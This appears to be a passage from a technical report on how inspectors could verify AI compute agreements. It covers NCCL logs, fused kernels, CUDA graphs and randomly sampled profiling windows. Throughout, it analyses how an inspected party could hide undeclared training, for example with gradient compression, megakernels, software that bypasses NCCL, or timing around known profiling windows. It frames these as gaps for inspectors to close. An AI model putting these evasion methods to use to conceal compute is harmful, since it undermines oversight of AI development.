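Training that uses only tensor parallelism is harder to recognize, because each GPU updates its own part of the model and never exchanges weight gradients. With 16,384 tokens per training step, the log would show 128 all-reduces of 134 MB for each step. A server that processes prompts in batches of 16,384 tokens would make 64 all-reduces of the same size for each batch. The time between all-reduces might still distinguish training from serving, because the backward pass does twice as much arithmetic between them as the forward pass.

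Gradient clipping could add another clue, because the GPUs combine their parts of the gradient norm in a small all-reduce, often of only four bytes. An inspector would have to ask specifically for this all-reduce to be logged, because AMD's version of Inspector drops messages under 8,192 bytes by default, according to *Using the RCCL Inspector plugin*.

### What groups show about the size of a job

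A large job usually combines several arrangements. AMD's *NCCL/RCCL collective operations guide* explains that programs define separate groups for them, such as one for tensor parallelism and another for data parallelism. If 512 GPUs train the example model and eight share each copy, every GPU belongs to a tensor-parallel group of eight and a data-parallel group of 64. Each GPU handles a billion weights, so it contributes 2 GB of gradients per update instead of 16 GB.

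An inspector with one GPU's log could estimate the number of GPUs in the job by multiplying the sizes of its communication groups, such as 8 and 64. If the job also used pipeline parallelism, the inspector would need to multiply by the number of pipeline stages too. Flight Recorder makes this easier because its file lists the ranks in each group, and PyTorch's default group includes every rank in the job.

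The number of GPUs matters because it limits how much training a job could do in a given time. At 400 TFLOP/s each, eight GPUs would need 36 days to perform 10²² operations, the threshold at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues begins to require approval. The 512 GPUs would reach that threshold in less than 14 hours and 10²³ operations in under six days.

Serving a model of this size doesn't usually need such large groups. A company could serve it on 512 GPUs as 64 separate copies that don't exchange data with each other. A group of 64 GPUs that repeatedly adds up 2 GB of data would be very difficult to explain as serving. Large all-to-all groups are less suspicious, because a company can serve a big model with its experts spread over many machines.

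Group names are weaker evidence than sizes. AMD's sample record has a group called "DP Group 0", where DP stands for data parallel, but AMD notes that the application chooses this name. Rank numbers don't identify physical chips. Inspector adds the machine's name and a process number, and in AMD's live-monitoring mode the file name includes the GPU's unique identifier. That would help match a log to a register of chips. However, NVIDIA designed the live-monitoring file to be overwritten continuously, so someone would have to collect the data during the job.

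### Why the logs of all ranks must agree

An all-reduce works only if every GPU in the group takes part. PyTorch requires any two ranks in a group to run matching collectives in the same order. NVIDIA requires the same number of elements and the same data type on every GPU, and warns that a mismatch can cause a hang, a crash or corrupted data.

PyTorch's tutorial deliberately breaks the rule in a program with two ranks. Each rank starts two all-reduces on a 3 by 4 array. Rank 0 then starts a third all-reduce, on a 4 by 5 array, but rank 1 skips it. Both ranks then start two more all-reduces on the 3 by 4 array.

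| Collective | Rank 0 | Rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 4 | 3 × 4 |
| 2 | 3 × 4 | 3 × 4 |
| 3 | 4 × 5 | 3 × 4 |
| 4 | 3 × 4 | 3 × 4 |
| 5 | 3 × 4 | – |

Flight Recorder's analysis program compares the two files and finds that rank 1 did not join the extra all-reduce. Such a mismatch usually stops the job. According to PyTorch, mismatches account for almost all of the communication timeouts that Meta's engineers have investigated.

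An inspector can use one GPU's log to check the others. NVIDIA's sample record comes from one of eight ranks, so complete logs from the other seven should each contain an all-reduce with the same group identifier, number and size. If the inspected party supplies only six of those logs, the inspector knows that one is missing. Comparing the logs can also help expose a falsified trace.

The rule doesn't hold for the flexible form of all-to-all that PyTorch offers, in which GPUs can send different amounts to one another, as they must when some experts receive more tokens than others. For these operations, the inspector has to check that the amount one GPU sends to another equals the amount the other is set to receive. Point-to-point transfers are also an exception, because they appear as a send on one side and a receive on the other.

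Hu and colleagues found that clocks on different machines can differ by around a millisecond even with synchronization software. A 0.5 MB all-reduce can finish in much less time than that, so sorting decode records by clock time could put them in the wrong order, and sorting by sequence number is safer. The recorded start of a receive is also unreliable because it marks when the GPU began waiting, not when the data arrived.

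The tool dPRO estimates a correction for each machine's clock, using the fact that no transfer can finish before it starts. If one machine records the start of a send at 10.0 ms and another records its arrival at 9.2 ms, the second clock must be at least 0.8 ms behind the first. dPRO also assumes that repeated transfers of the same array take similar times and that GPUs in one machine share a clock. It then finds the corrections that best fit all the records, which takes a few seconds.

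Records can also be missing for innocent reasons. *Where Did My NCCL Calls Go?* (Laso, Salimi Beni and colleagues, 2026) compared profilers on a supercomputer with A100 GPUs. In short benchmarks on eight GPUs, Inspector recorded only 65–70% of the calls, and for some processes it produced no file at all. According to the paper, Inspector can lose records if it writes them to disk too rarely. In a real training run on 16 GPUs, it recorded all 18,960 all-reduces but only 65% of the broadcasts and 31% of the 16 all-gathers. The paper's own tool, ncclsee, recorded every call in both tests.

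An inspector should therefore test the chosen recorder on a known job before treating gaps as suspicious. This is especially important for fully sharded training, which depends on all-gathers and reduce-scatters. Laso and colleagues did not test a fully sharded job.

### How much a continuous log would hold

Flight Recorder's log covers only a short period. Fully sharded training of the example model runs about 100 collectives per step, so 2,000 entries would cover roughly 20 steps, or 40 seconds. In tensor-parallel decode, the same number of entries would cover about 31 steps, which could take as little as 60 ms.

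Inspector writes to disk instead. AMD estimates 200 to 500 bytes per record, so the training job would produce 10 to 25 kB per second on each GPU, or about 6 to 15 GB in a week. By comparison, the earlier estimate for a full kernel trace of decode was 53 MB per second. NVIDIA promotes Inspector as light enough to leave on in production, and Laso and colleagues measured a difference of only microseconds in a 0.25 ms all-reduce.

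Decode would produce far more records, up to 34,000 per second on each GPU. An inspector could agree to a minimum message size of 1 MB to leave most of them out. This would keep the example model's gradient exchanges but make small ones easier to hide.

### Training that leaves little in the log

Gradient compression makes the messages smaller, and Hu and colleagues list it among ordinary methods of speeding up training. Sending one bit per gradient would reduce the example model's 16 GB to 1 GB. Another method sends only the largest 1% of the gradients. With two bytes for each value and four for its position, that is 480 MB per GPU. Each GPU picks different positions, so the log might show all-gathers instead of all-reduces. The rank-8 LoRA adapters from the earlier example need even less, with 6.8 MB of gradients, the same as the tensor-parallel data for 832 tokens. An inspector who looked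 only for messages as large as the model would miss all of these, but regular repetition of the same sizes would still be a reason to look further.

Low-communication training reduces the number of exchanges instead. In methods such as DiLoCo, separate groups of GPUs each train a copy of the model for perhaps hundreds of steps before they combine the changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, the example job would combine its copies about every 16 minutes. A ten-second window would capture this about 1% of the time, and Flight Recorder would usually have overwritten the entry before anyone requested it. A continuous log would retain the entry if the exchange went through NCCL. The groups could instead exchange files over an ordinary network, and each group would then look like a small independent job. But GPUs within each group would normally still exchange gradients at every step, so the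 log would still show training, though the job would look smaller than it was.

Training on a single GPU needs no communication between GPUs, but it is slow. At 400 TFLOP/s, one GPU would take about 290 days to perform 10²² operations. A single-GPU job matters under the draft agreement mainly if the party later combines its results with those of many other jobs.

Software that bypasses NCCL is a more serious problem, because it can hide communication in a job of any size. Hu and colleagues describe parameter servers, machines that collect gradients from the GPUs and send back the combined result without an all-reduce. Legitimate serving software bypasses NCCL too. vLLM has its own all-reduce for small messages within a machine, and DeepSeek has published a separate library for expert-parallel traffic. A genuine server's NCCL log may therefore contain few of the 64 all-reduces per decode step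 that the example predicts, and an inspector can't treat their absence as a sign of concealment.

A kernel trace can fill part of this gap because it lists custom communication kernels, but it misses transfers in which a network card reads GPU memory directly, without a kernel. The inspector could also compare the log with independent measurements of network traffic between machines, one of the methods in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Those measurements would not cover the links between GPUs inside a machine.

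Weight transfers can cause the opposite error, making serving machines appear to take part in training. A server that receives a new copy of the example model gets 16 GB, the same amount as a full set of gradients. The operation is usually different because nothing needs to be added up, so the sender can use a broadcast or point-to-point transfers. But broadcasts also occur in training, and the run by Laso and colleagues had almost as many broadcasts as all-reduces.

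For reinforcement learning, transfers of model weights may be the best evidence in the log. To receive weights through NCCL, the GPUs that generate text have to join a group with the sender. That group would connect machines declared as serving to the machines that train the model. The NCCL logs will not show the connection if the training machines save the weights to shared storage and the servers load them from there.

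## How compilers and fused kernels hide what a kernel does

The kernel names in the earlier excerpts are typical of programs that run one operator at a time. Production software often compiles a model first, which merges operators, renames kernels and groups their launches. The compiled model does the same computation, but a reader can match much less of the trace to the model.

### One layer traced three ways

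In the example model, the second half of a layer normalizes the tokens and multiplies them by each of two 4,096 by 14,336 matrices. It applies SiLU, a simple function of one number, to every element of the first product, then multiplies the two products element by element. It multiplies the result by a third matrix to return to a width of 4,096 and adds the output to its original input.

PyTorch normally runs in eager mode, launching each operator as soon as the Python code reaches it. The trace lists `aten::mm` twice, then `aten::silu`, `aten::mul`, `aten::mm` and `aten::add`, and its records link each operator to its own kernel.

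The function `torch.compile` analyses the model's code in advance and generates faster kernels for it. Its default compiler, TorchInductor, writes them in Triton, a language for GPU programs. Chu and Li explain that TorchInductor uses existing libraries for operators such as matrix products and merges elementwise operations, sums and normalization. SiLU and the multiplication become one kernel with a name such as `triton_poi_fused_mul_silu_0`, where `poi` stands for pointwise. With 8,192 tokens, the GPU then doesn't have to write a 235 MB intermediate result to memory and read it back, which would take about 0.14 ms. The final addition can merge with the next layer's normalization, so one kernel may contain operations from two layers.

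PyTorch's *Profiling to understand torch.compile performance* (2023) explains how to read a trace of a compiled model. Matrix products that run through a library keep their operator records and shapes. For a generated kernel, the guide says the CPU record contains little beyond the name and launch details, and lacks the input shapes and data types recorded for an ordinary operator. It is easier to tell whether a kernel belongs to the forward or backward pass, because PyTorch compiles the two separately and labels the backward pass `CompiledFunctionBackward`.

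Whether a trace shows descriptive kernel names depends on a PyTorch setting. According to AMD's *Triton kernel performance model in TraceLens*, PyTorch 2.4 and 2.5 name the kernels `triton_0`, `triton_1` and so on unless the user turns on descriptive names, which later versions use by default. But PyTorch's *TorchInductor GPU Profiling* for version 2.6 still lists the short names as the default. An inspector would therefore have to ask for the setting as well as the version. An analyst can't restore the descriptive names afterwards, because the setting must be on when the trace is captured.

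The third trace lacks the shapes and the links to individual operators because the program replays the same kernels from a CUDA graph, so the CPU no longer runs the operators. A graph can cover a large part of a training step. In *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents wrote a dedicated training program for each combination of model and hardware. In one program, a single graph replaced about 300 launches in the forward pass. The paper's appendices are inconsistent about whether the final version also put the loss and backward pass into the graph.

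| What survives | Eager mode | `torch.compile` | CUDA graph replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Library or PyTorch name | Generated name for merged operators | Same as before capture |
| Shape | Yes, if recording is on | Only for operators left to libraries | No |
| Operator link | One operator per kernel | Partial, through the generated name | One link to the whole graph |
| Phase | Yes, from operator records | Yes, from labels on compiled regions | Only from names, order and durations |

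XLA, Google's compiler for frameworks such as JAX, similarly hides what kernels do. It compiles whole functions and gives merged kernels generic names such as `fusion.12`. But it also stores a description of each operation's origin, and in JAX the descriptions of backward operations normally contain the word `transpose`. A developer can remove these descriptions without changing the computation.

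### A whole forward pass in one launch

*AutoMegaKernel* (2026) points out that a CUDA graph still consists of separate kernels, which pass results to one another through GPU memory. A megakernel replaces them with one persistent kernel. After the CPU launches it, this kernel stays on the GPU and works through a list of tasks, using counters to check when each task's inputs are ready. An ordinary decode step takes several hundred kernels, according to *ForgeMegakernel* (2026), but as a megakernel it appears as one row in the trace.

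For the example model, that row would last at least 4.8 ms and repeat for every generated token. The timing would be consistent with decode, but the row would not show attention, cache writes or the sizes of the matrix products.

Recent megakernel papers mostly concern serving. *MPK* (2025) presents a compiler that turns a model's multi-GPU inference, including communication between the GPUs, into one megakernel. *AutoMegaKernel* uses an AI agent to compile a model's forward pass, and *ForgeMegakernel* covers decode. Before these compilers, engineers wrote megakernels by hand for particular models, such as a one-billion-weight Llama.

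None of these three papers puts a complete training step into one kernel, and training has less to gain from it than decoding does. *Chronicals* (Nair, 2026) estimates that each launch takes 5 to 10 microseconds. That is at most 0.6% of the 1.6 ms matrix product in the training excerpt, but a third to two-thirds of the 15 microseconds estimated earlier for an average decode kernel. A party could still, in principle, write a training megakernel.

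A fused kernel can also hide communication between GPUs. *Eliminating Hidden Serialization in Multi-Node Megakernel Communication* (2026) describes a persistent kernel on each GPU that the CPU launches only once. The paper cites up to 550 launches for one mixture-of-experts layer in ordinary software. Because this megakernel also handles communication, the trace has no separate collective kernels, and an NCCL log may omit the exchanges.

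A short profiling window could miss a persistent kernel that keeps running from step to step. CUPTI completes a kernel's record only when the kernel finishes, so if the kernel starts before the window and ends after it, the trace could be empty even though the GPU was busy.

### What fusion leaves of an Adam update

Fusion removes names and intermediate results, but it can't remove the data a calculation needs. The table divides an AdamW update into six operations and counts the arrays each one reads and writes. Each array holds one number per weight.

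| Operation | Arrays read | Arrays written |
|---|---|---|
| Update the average m with the gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Update the average v with the squared gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Take the square root of v and add ε | 1 | 1 |
| Divide m by the result | 2 | 1 |
| Shrink the weights slightly (weight decay) | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract the scaled result from the weights | 2 | 1 |
| All six in one fused kernel | 4 | 3 |

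Run as separate kernels, the six operations read or write 16 arrays in total. For one GPU's billion weights in the eight-GPU example, at four bytes per number, they move 64 GB, which takes 19 ms at the H100's full memory bandwidth. The fused kernel moves only 28 GB in 8.4 ms, as estimated earlier. Nair similarly merges six operations into one Triton kernel, but the gradient norm still needs a separate kernel.

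Renaming the fused kernel to `triton_0` would not change the 28 GB of memory traffic, which hardware counters could measure. Serving normally has no reason to read four arrays of this size and rewrite three of them at every step.

More aggressive fusion can remove the gradient's memory traffic. *FORGE* (Kukreja, Prasad et al., 2026) puts the weight-gradient product and the optimizer into the same kernel. The kernel computes a small tile of the gradient, uses it to update the matching weights and averages, and discards it without writing it to GPU memory. With 16-bit numbers, this cuts the traffic from 16 bytes per weight, including the gradient's original write, to 12.

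The trace then contains no separate optimizer kernel for those layers. A developer would have good reason to want this, because it can save time and memory. On Llama 3.1 8B with 512 tokens per step, Kukreja and colleagues measured 110 ms per step, compared with 134 ms for an ordinary fused AdamW, and peak memory fell from 60 to 48 GB. The kernel still has to read and rewrite the weights and both averages, and data-parallel training still has to exchange gradients.

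Fused kernels from He and colleagues hide other familiar trace records. One kernel clips the gradients, applies Adam and writes the 16-bit copy of the weights. Another design computes the input and weight gradients and sums gradients across GPUs in a single kernel. An inspector with a list of standard backward, reduce-scatter and optimizer kernels could find few matches in this ordinary training software.

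### Recovering a kernel's identity

The compiler's own records are usually the simplest place to start. In debug mode, TorchInductor saves the source code of each generated kernel with a comment listing the original operators, which connects the kernel to the model's code. A reader could learn from this that `triton_0` performs SiLU and a multiplication, even though the trace no longer shows it.

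Chu and Li built such maps into their tool, Operator Profiler, and report that they typically raise the share of run time the tool can attribute by 5 to 15 percentage points. When a program uses a CUDA graph, the tool saves the operator links during capture and reapplies them at replay. An inspector who receives only the replay would therefore also want the records from capture.

A map covers only the operations that the compiler analysed. In the PyTorch forum thread *Investigating toch custom ops using torch.compile*, a user reports that Triton kernels launched from vLLM's custom operators do not appear in the compiler's graph. vLLM runs attention through a custom operator, so the map may omit one of the most informative kernels in a server.

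Names alone also can't connect a kernel to its hardware counters. GPT-2 has 12 layers that run the same matrix products, so a trace contains many rows with identical names. Operator Profiler tells them apart by invocation-order matching (described earlier), which depends on the program repeating its kernels in the same order. A live server's requests keep changing, and so would its kernel order, so an inspector would need to replay a fixed set of requests. Chu and Li tested three forward-pass workloads on one GPU, so their tests didn't cover backward passes or communication between GPUs.

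If the inspected party has only the compiled program, binary-level tracing can show some of what happens inside a kernel. *WARPLINE* (Yin, Grover and Zhou, 2026) analyses the machine instructions and inserts commands that record when groups of threads load data, start matrix operations and wait for one another. On NVIDIA's B200, the median slowdown across 35 kernels was 1.2%, and a median of 99.9% of the executed instructions stayed unchanged. The tool also worked on three kernels from NVIDIA's closed-source libraries.

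Warpline could reveal matrix arithmetic inside a kernel whose name suggests a memory copy. It would be less useful for telling a forward product from a weight gradient, because both consist of loads and matrix operations in a loop. It could also be useful for examining a megakernel, but the tests covered kernels for operations such as convolution, attention and matrix multiplication, not whole models. It currently supports only B200-class GPUs, so it would not work on the example H100.

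A formal check can establish what a kernel computes. *SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that takes a kernel in PTX, NVIDIA's intermediate instruction language, along with fixed input shapes and launch settings. The tool checks that the threads cannot interfere with one another in ways that change the result, then derives a formula for each output and tries to prove that it matches a reference function, usually written in PyTorch.

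Suppose the inspected party says that an unfamiliar kernel multiplies matrices A and B. Each output should then equal a sum of products over one long dimension. The kernel may split that sum into blocks of 64 terms, so SentryWard checks that the blocks include every term exactly once. A successful proof covers all input values that meet the stated conditions, not just the ones someone tested.

Wu and colleagues ran SentryWard on 189 kernel configurations from 12 libraries and compilers, all for Blackwell GPUs. It verified 105 and flagged 64 for possible errors. It could not handle 17 because their control flow depended on the data, failed to prove two others equivalent to their references, and ran out of its analysis budget on the last. Successful checks took a median of 15 seconds.

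A failed check is not a reliable sign of cheating. The flagged kernels include 16 of the 21 configurations from FlashAttention, which many honest developers use. Several of the reported problems were bugs that developers confirmed and fixed. SentryWard treats numbers as exact, so its proofs ignore rounding.

Proving what function a kernel computes is most useful when that function is distinctive of training or serving. Proof that a kernel performs an Adam update, for example, would leave almost no doubt that it is used for training. Training and serving both multiply matrices, so an inspector with proof that a kernel does this would still need the matrix shapes and the surrounding kernels to identify a weight gradient.

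| Method | What it needs | Tested on | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler maps | Debug files from compilation | Two compiled workloads in Chu and Li's study | Miss custom operators and closed libraries |
| Operator Profiler | The program, several identical runs and, for fused kernels, compiler maps | Three forward-pass workloads on one GPU | Needs repeatable execution |
| Warpline | The compiled kernel and a GPU to run it | 38 kernels on the B200 | Shows instructions, not operators |
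| SentryWard | PTX, shapes, launch settings and a reference function | 189 configurations, of which it verified 105 | Fixed shapes, no data-dependent control flow, no rounding |

These methods are meant for people debugging or speeding up their own software, who have no reason to supply a false map or submit code for a kernel that never ran. An inspector can't assume that the map and code are genuine. The result applies to a suspicious row in a trace only if the inspector can show that the analysed kernel is the one that ran, for instance by copying the binary from the machine or by compiling the source independently and comparing the output with the machine's binary.

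### What a rule could require

Whoever builds the software chooses a kernel's name, either directly or through a compiler they control. An inspector can use names to find interesting rows in a trace quickly, but shouldn't rely on them to classify the work. An agreement could require more information, with drawbacks that depend on what it requires.

| Requirement | Performance cost | What it discloses |
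|---|---|---|
| Descriptive kernel names | Almost none | Which operators the compiler merged |
| Compiler maps and records from graph capture | Extra time and storage during compilation | Generated code and much of the model's structure |
| Source code for all kernels | None while the job runs | The party's own optimizations, possibly including trade secrets |
| No CUDA graphs during sampled windows | Small in one training job, potentially large in decode | Operator sequence, and shapes if recorded |
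| An eager-mode run | Often large, but only during the run | Operators, shapes and phases in readable form |

Measurements by He and colleagues give a rough idea of how much longer training would take without fusion. On 16 H100s, their engine ran at 30.45% of the GPUs' peak arithmetic rate without fusion and at 41.66% after all the later changes. At the lower rate, the same training would take 37% longer. Not all of that difference comes from fusion, because the later changes also improved communication and fixed errors. Nair credits `torch.compile` with a 1.5-fold speedup, but that figure is hard to interpret as a separate contribution because the speedups listed for the individual optimizations multiply to about 5.1, while the reported total is 3.51.

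A short eager run would reduce a training job's output much less than running the whole job that way. If the job ran without fusion for one minute in every hour, at He and colleagues' starting rate, it would lose about 0.45% of its output, plus the time needed to switch programs. Memory could be a bigger obstacle, because a job that fits on its GPUs only with fused kernels might not run in eager mode at all.

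Serving could slow down more. Nair estimates that unoptimized PyTorch makes about 50 launches per layer, which would be 1,600 for the example model's 32 layers. At 5 to 10 microseconds each, the CPU would need 8 to 16 ms to issue them, while a decode step for one request can take as little as 4.8 ms. A step for 64 requests with long conversations takes at least 15 ms, so the CPU could issue most of the launches while the GPU is working.

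A more modest requirement would be to turn off CUDA graphs but keep the fused kernels. In He and colleagues' training job, graphs raised utilization by less than half a percentage point, so banning them in sampled training windows would reduce utilization very little. Decode depends on graphs much more, and *ForgeMegakernel* notes that vLLM and SGLang replay decode steps from them by default.

Separate kernels need not be slower than a megakernel either. *Understanding GPU Megakernels* (Qiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt two decode megakernels for the H100 as separate kernels, using the original code for each operator. Each new kernel could begin its setup before the previous one finished. One version ran 5.7% faster than its megakernel, and the other performed about the same. Each new design would need its own rebuild, but the result weakens any claim that good performance always requires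 a megakernel.

An eager run produces a readable trace, but that trace comes from a different program from the compiled one under inspection. The inspected party could provide a serving program for the eager run and use something else afterwards. To check for this, an inspector could give both versions the same inputs and compare their outputs, or the updated weights if the job is training, allowing for small rounding differences.

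Compiler maps and graph-capture records are probably the best default requirement. They are easy to provide, and they explain many of the generated kernels without exposing the entire code base. The inspector could then request source code for the few unexplained kernels that take the most time. For a megakernel, a list of its tasks would serve the same purpose as a compiler map. *MPK* and *AutoMegaKernel* both build a graph of tasks before they generate the final kernel, so their users could provide that graph.

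Developers fuse kernels and replay graphs to make their jobs run faster, and popular serving software does some of this by default, so an opaque trace is not evidence of concealment. Even a party that cooperates fully may have gaps in its kernel-to-operator map, because kernels from a closed library, such as the one in Chu and Li's recurrent-network test, have no operator links. Treating every such gap as suspicious would mostly flag people who use standard software.

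## Profiling a whole fleet by sampling

Recording everything that a large fleet of GPUs does would produce too much data to keep. *EROICA* (Guan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a detailed trace of one GPU in a training job grows by at least 100 MB per second, so a job on 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1 TB per second. Companies therefore record a small share of the time and estimate the rest. An inspector would have to sample too, but the inspected party may want the estimate to be wrong.

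### How companies profile running fleets

Google began profiling its fleet before GPUs dominated data centres. *Google-Wide Profiling* (Rus, Ren and Shi, 2010) describes a system that profiled the company's data centres continuously "with negligible overhead". *SysOM-AI* (2026), which presents a newer profiler for AI training, credits Google's system with pioneering the practice. Google Cloud now offers customers a profiler that slows a program by less than 5% while it collects data. Averaged over time and over all copies of the program, the slowdown is commonly less than 0.5%. Those figures would fit a profiler that collects data about a tenth of the time.

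Meta's *Strobelight* (2025) describes a program that decides when to run each of 42 profilers, some for GPUs, on all the company's production machines. Engineers can start a profiler by hand, run it continuously or set a trigger. A few profilers also run by default at random times. Suppose a team wants 40,000 readings an hour from a service on 1,000 machines. The program starts with a low probability of running on each machine, counts the readings it collects in a day, and adjusts the probability for the next day. The probability can differ between machines, so each reading has a weight. If one machine has a one-in-ten chance and another has one in a hundred, a reading from the second counts ten times as much.

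Strobelight's best-known result came when an engineer noticed that an advertising service was unintentionally copying an array. He added one character to the code, which saved the capacity of an estimated 15,000 servers a year.

Meta's open-source monitor, Dynolog, takes coarser readings. Guan and colleagues note that it can also start PyTorch's profiler through a plugin, but that Dynolog's own diagnosis uses only hardware readings.

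EROICA, which Alibaba Cloud runs on a fleet of about 100,000 GPUs, collects traces much like those an inspector would want. It times each training step by watching two Python functions, one that loads data and one that updates the weights. It starts recording if the last 50 steps averaged more than 5% slower than the fastest recent step, or if the job appears to have stalled. It then records the same steps on all of the job's GPUs with PyTorch's profiler, while Nsight Systems samples the hardware 10,000 times a second. A program on each machine reduces the trace to a short summary. The summary gives each function's share of the job's critical path (the work that determines how long a step takes) and the average and variation of the function's hardware use.

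Over a year and a half, EROICA found the cause of 78 of the 80 serious slowdowns that Alibaba's other tools had failed to explain. In one job on 3,400 GPUs, three processes were slow to prepare memory and held up all the others. Engineers commonly trace only one fixed machine, and would probably have missed these three processes that way. Even if they had picked processes at random, they would have had to trace about 2,150 of the 3,400 for a 95% chance of including at least one of the three. This is why EROICA records every process at once.

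NVIDIA uses a method that needs no trace. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, calculate a figure called Overall FLOP Utilization, or OFU, from two hardware readings:

OFU = share of cycles with tensor cores active × (clock speed / maximum clock speed)

Tensor cores are the circuits that multiply matrices. If they are active for 45% of cycles and the clock runs at 1,650 MHz out of a possible 1,830, OFU is 45% × 1,650/1,830, or about 41%. The calculation requires no change to the user's program, which is useful because only about 20% of the workloads in NVIDIA's internal fleet reported their own utilization.

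Pedersen and colleagues compared OFU with the self-reported utilization of 608 training jobs. The correlation was 0.53, and it rose to 0.78 when they left out 82 jobs whose software had miscounted its operations. One such job reported 54% utilization when OFU was 26%. OFU was also unexpectedly low for a robotics model on 256 GPUs. The team needed a PyTorch trace to find the cause, which was a debugging setting left on. Turning it off raised OFU by a factor of 2.5.

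| System | What starts a recording | What it records | Cost to the job | Data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strobelight | Random schedule, request or trigger | Depends on the profiler | No overall figure published | Readings in a searchable database |
| Dynolog | Runs continuously | GPU readings every 10 s | No figure in Guan and colleagues' comparison | Hardware readings |
| EROICA | A slow or stalled job | 20 s on every GPU in the job | A pause of about 20 s afterwards | 30 KB per GPU, from 3 GB of raw data |
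| OFU | Runs continuously | Two readings every 30 s | None, according to NVIDIA | About 1.4 MB per GPU per month, at 8 bytes per reading |

OFU would show an inspector which GPUs were doing a lot of matrix arithmetic throughout a month, but not whether they were training or serving. EROICA's traces could show that, but EROICA records them only when a job slows down, so it would miss a hidden training job that ran smoothly.

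### Who chooses the window and who keeps the file

These systems serve people who want accurate results about their own jobs. Everyone involved wants to correct errors, such as the miscounted jobs at NVIDIA. Meta lets teams decide which additional profilers run on their services, how often and for how long. Alibaba's customers turn EROICA on by adding a line to their training code. An inspected party with something to hide would use this freedom to avoid producing evidence, so the inspector has to control the settings.

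The inspector should pick the GPU and the starting time at random, separately for each window, and keep the schedule secret. Meta randomizes its profiling because a recording at noon every day would hide how traffic varies. A cheat who knew about a noon recording could stop training at noon. The robotics lab in NVIDIA's study sometimes traces the first few steps of a job to help its engineers find mistakes, but a cheat could evade this check by running a serving program for those steps and starting training later.

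The inspected party also needs protection, since an inspector could claim to have chosen at random while looking for trade secrets. The inspector could give the party a hash of the schedule in advance, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the schedule. After the month ends, the inspector reveals the schedule, and the party checks it against the hash.

The raw trace should stay on site because it reveals details of the model, but the party should not be able to replace it. As soon as a window ends, the machine could send the inspector a hash of the trace. The trace could then go into storage that neither side can open alone. Three thousand windows of EROICA's size would take about 9 TB, which is easy to store.

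A summary like EROICA's could leave the site more safely than the raw file. It would normally show that backward kernels ran and how much of the window they took. It leaves out the kernels' order and individual durations, so the inspector would still need the raw file to look for impossible timings.

### How long a window should last

Suppose that a phase lasts *d* seconds and recurs every *P* seconds, and that a window of *w* seconds starts at a random moment. The window meets the phase if it starts during the phase or less than *w* seconds before it. Those starting times fill *w* + *d* seconds of each cycle, so the probability is:

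min(1, (w + d) / P)

In the example training job, a step lasts 1.97 s, including 1.31 s for the backward pass. The probability that a half-second window overlaps the backward pass is (0.5 + 1.31) / 1.97, or 92%. The optimizer update lasts only about 0.008 s, so the probability that the window overlaps it is 26%.

The table applies the formula to three window lengths. The last row assumes the reinforcement learning project from the section on serving, where the GPUs take 117 s to generate 500,000 tokens each, then 60 s to train on them, and repeat.

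| Work to be caught | 0.5 s window | 2 s window | 20 s window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward pass, ordinary step | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Optimizer update, ordinary step | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| Optimizer update every 63 s, after 32 micro-batches | 0.8% | 3% | 32% |
| Training phase in reinforcement learning | 34% | 35% | 45% |

A window must be longer than the forward pass, 0.66 s here, to guarantee that it includes backward work, so larger jobs can need longer windows. The production jobs that Guan and colleagues describe took between 3.5 and 10.5 s per step. If a single forward pass takes up a third of a 10.5-second step, the window has to be longer than 3.5 s. Five seconds would be a reasonable default, and the inspector could lengthen it for declared jobs with slower steps.

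Beyond that, adding windows is more useful than lengthening them. In the reinforcement learning example, one 20-second window would miss the training phase more than half of the time. Forty half-second windows spread randomly over the month would record for the same total time, but the chance of them all missing it would be less than one in a million. This comparison leaves out the fixed overhead of starting and saving each recording, which is a reason not to make windows extremely short.

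### How many windows to record

Suppose that undeclared training takes up a fraction *f* of a site's GPU time. A window on a randomly chosen GPU at a randomly chosen time lands on that training with probability *f*. The chance that at least one of *n* independent windows does so is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If *f* is 5%, 59 windows give a 95% chance of at least one hit, assuming every window that lands on training reveals it. Some will fall entirely within a forward pass, and an analyst or automatic classifier will misread others. If only 90% of the windows that land on training reveal it, *f* becomes 0.9*f* in the calculation, and the number of windows needed rises to 66.

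The next table repeats the calculation for smaller shares, using the site with 10,000 H100s over 30 days.

| Undeclared share | Chip-hours | What they could produce | Windows for a 95% chance | If each detects training 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 360,000 | 10²⁴ operations at the full 16-bit rate, with some to spare | 59 | 66 |
| 2% | 144,000 | 10²⁴ operations at the full 8-bit rate | 149 | 165 |
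| 0.2% | 14,400 | 10²³ operations at the full 8-bit rate | 1,497 | 1,663 |
| 0.1% | 7,200 | 10²² operations at 400 TFLOP/s | 2,995 | 3,328 |

To detect a run at the draft agreement's 10²² threshold for approval, the inspector would need about 3,000 five-second windows a month, or 100 a day. These windows would cover only about four of the 7.2 million GPU-hours. Organizing 100 surprise recordings a day would be harder than storing them.

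Sampling also helps with unexplained time that accumulates from month to month. If the inspector records one window for every *R* GPU-hours, a party that trains secretly for 3*R* GPU-hours faces about a 95% chance of at least one hit, whether over a month or a year. At 149 windows a month, 3*R* is about 145,000 GPU-hours.

*Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of formula for a different purpose. It proposes that GPU owners volunteer small samples of performance data to chip designers. Each GPU would record one kernel in every *N*, from a random starting point, so the chance of recording a particular kernel at least once in *u* runs is 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)ᵘ. With *N* = 100 and 1,000 runs, a miss is very unlikely. In a simulation of 100,000 GPUs, the method covered over 99% of applications within eight hours and slowed them by an average of 0.045%.

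That efficiency depends on many people running the same popular programs, and there is no reason to expect that of a hidden training run. Single kernels, seen without the operations around them, would also be much less useful to an inspector.

The fraction *f* counts only GPU time spent on training. If a reinforcement learning project uses 5% of the site's GPU time but spends two-thirds of that generating text, only 1.7% of windows will land on its training phase, and the inspector needs 179 windows instead of 59.

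### Windows that are not independent

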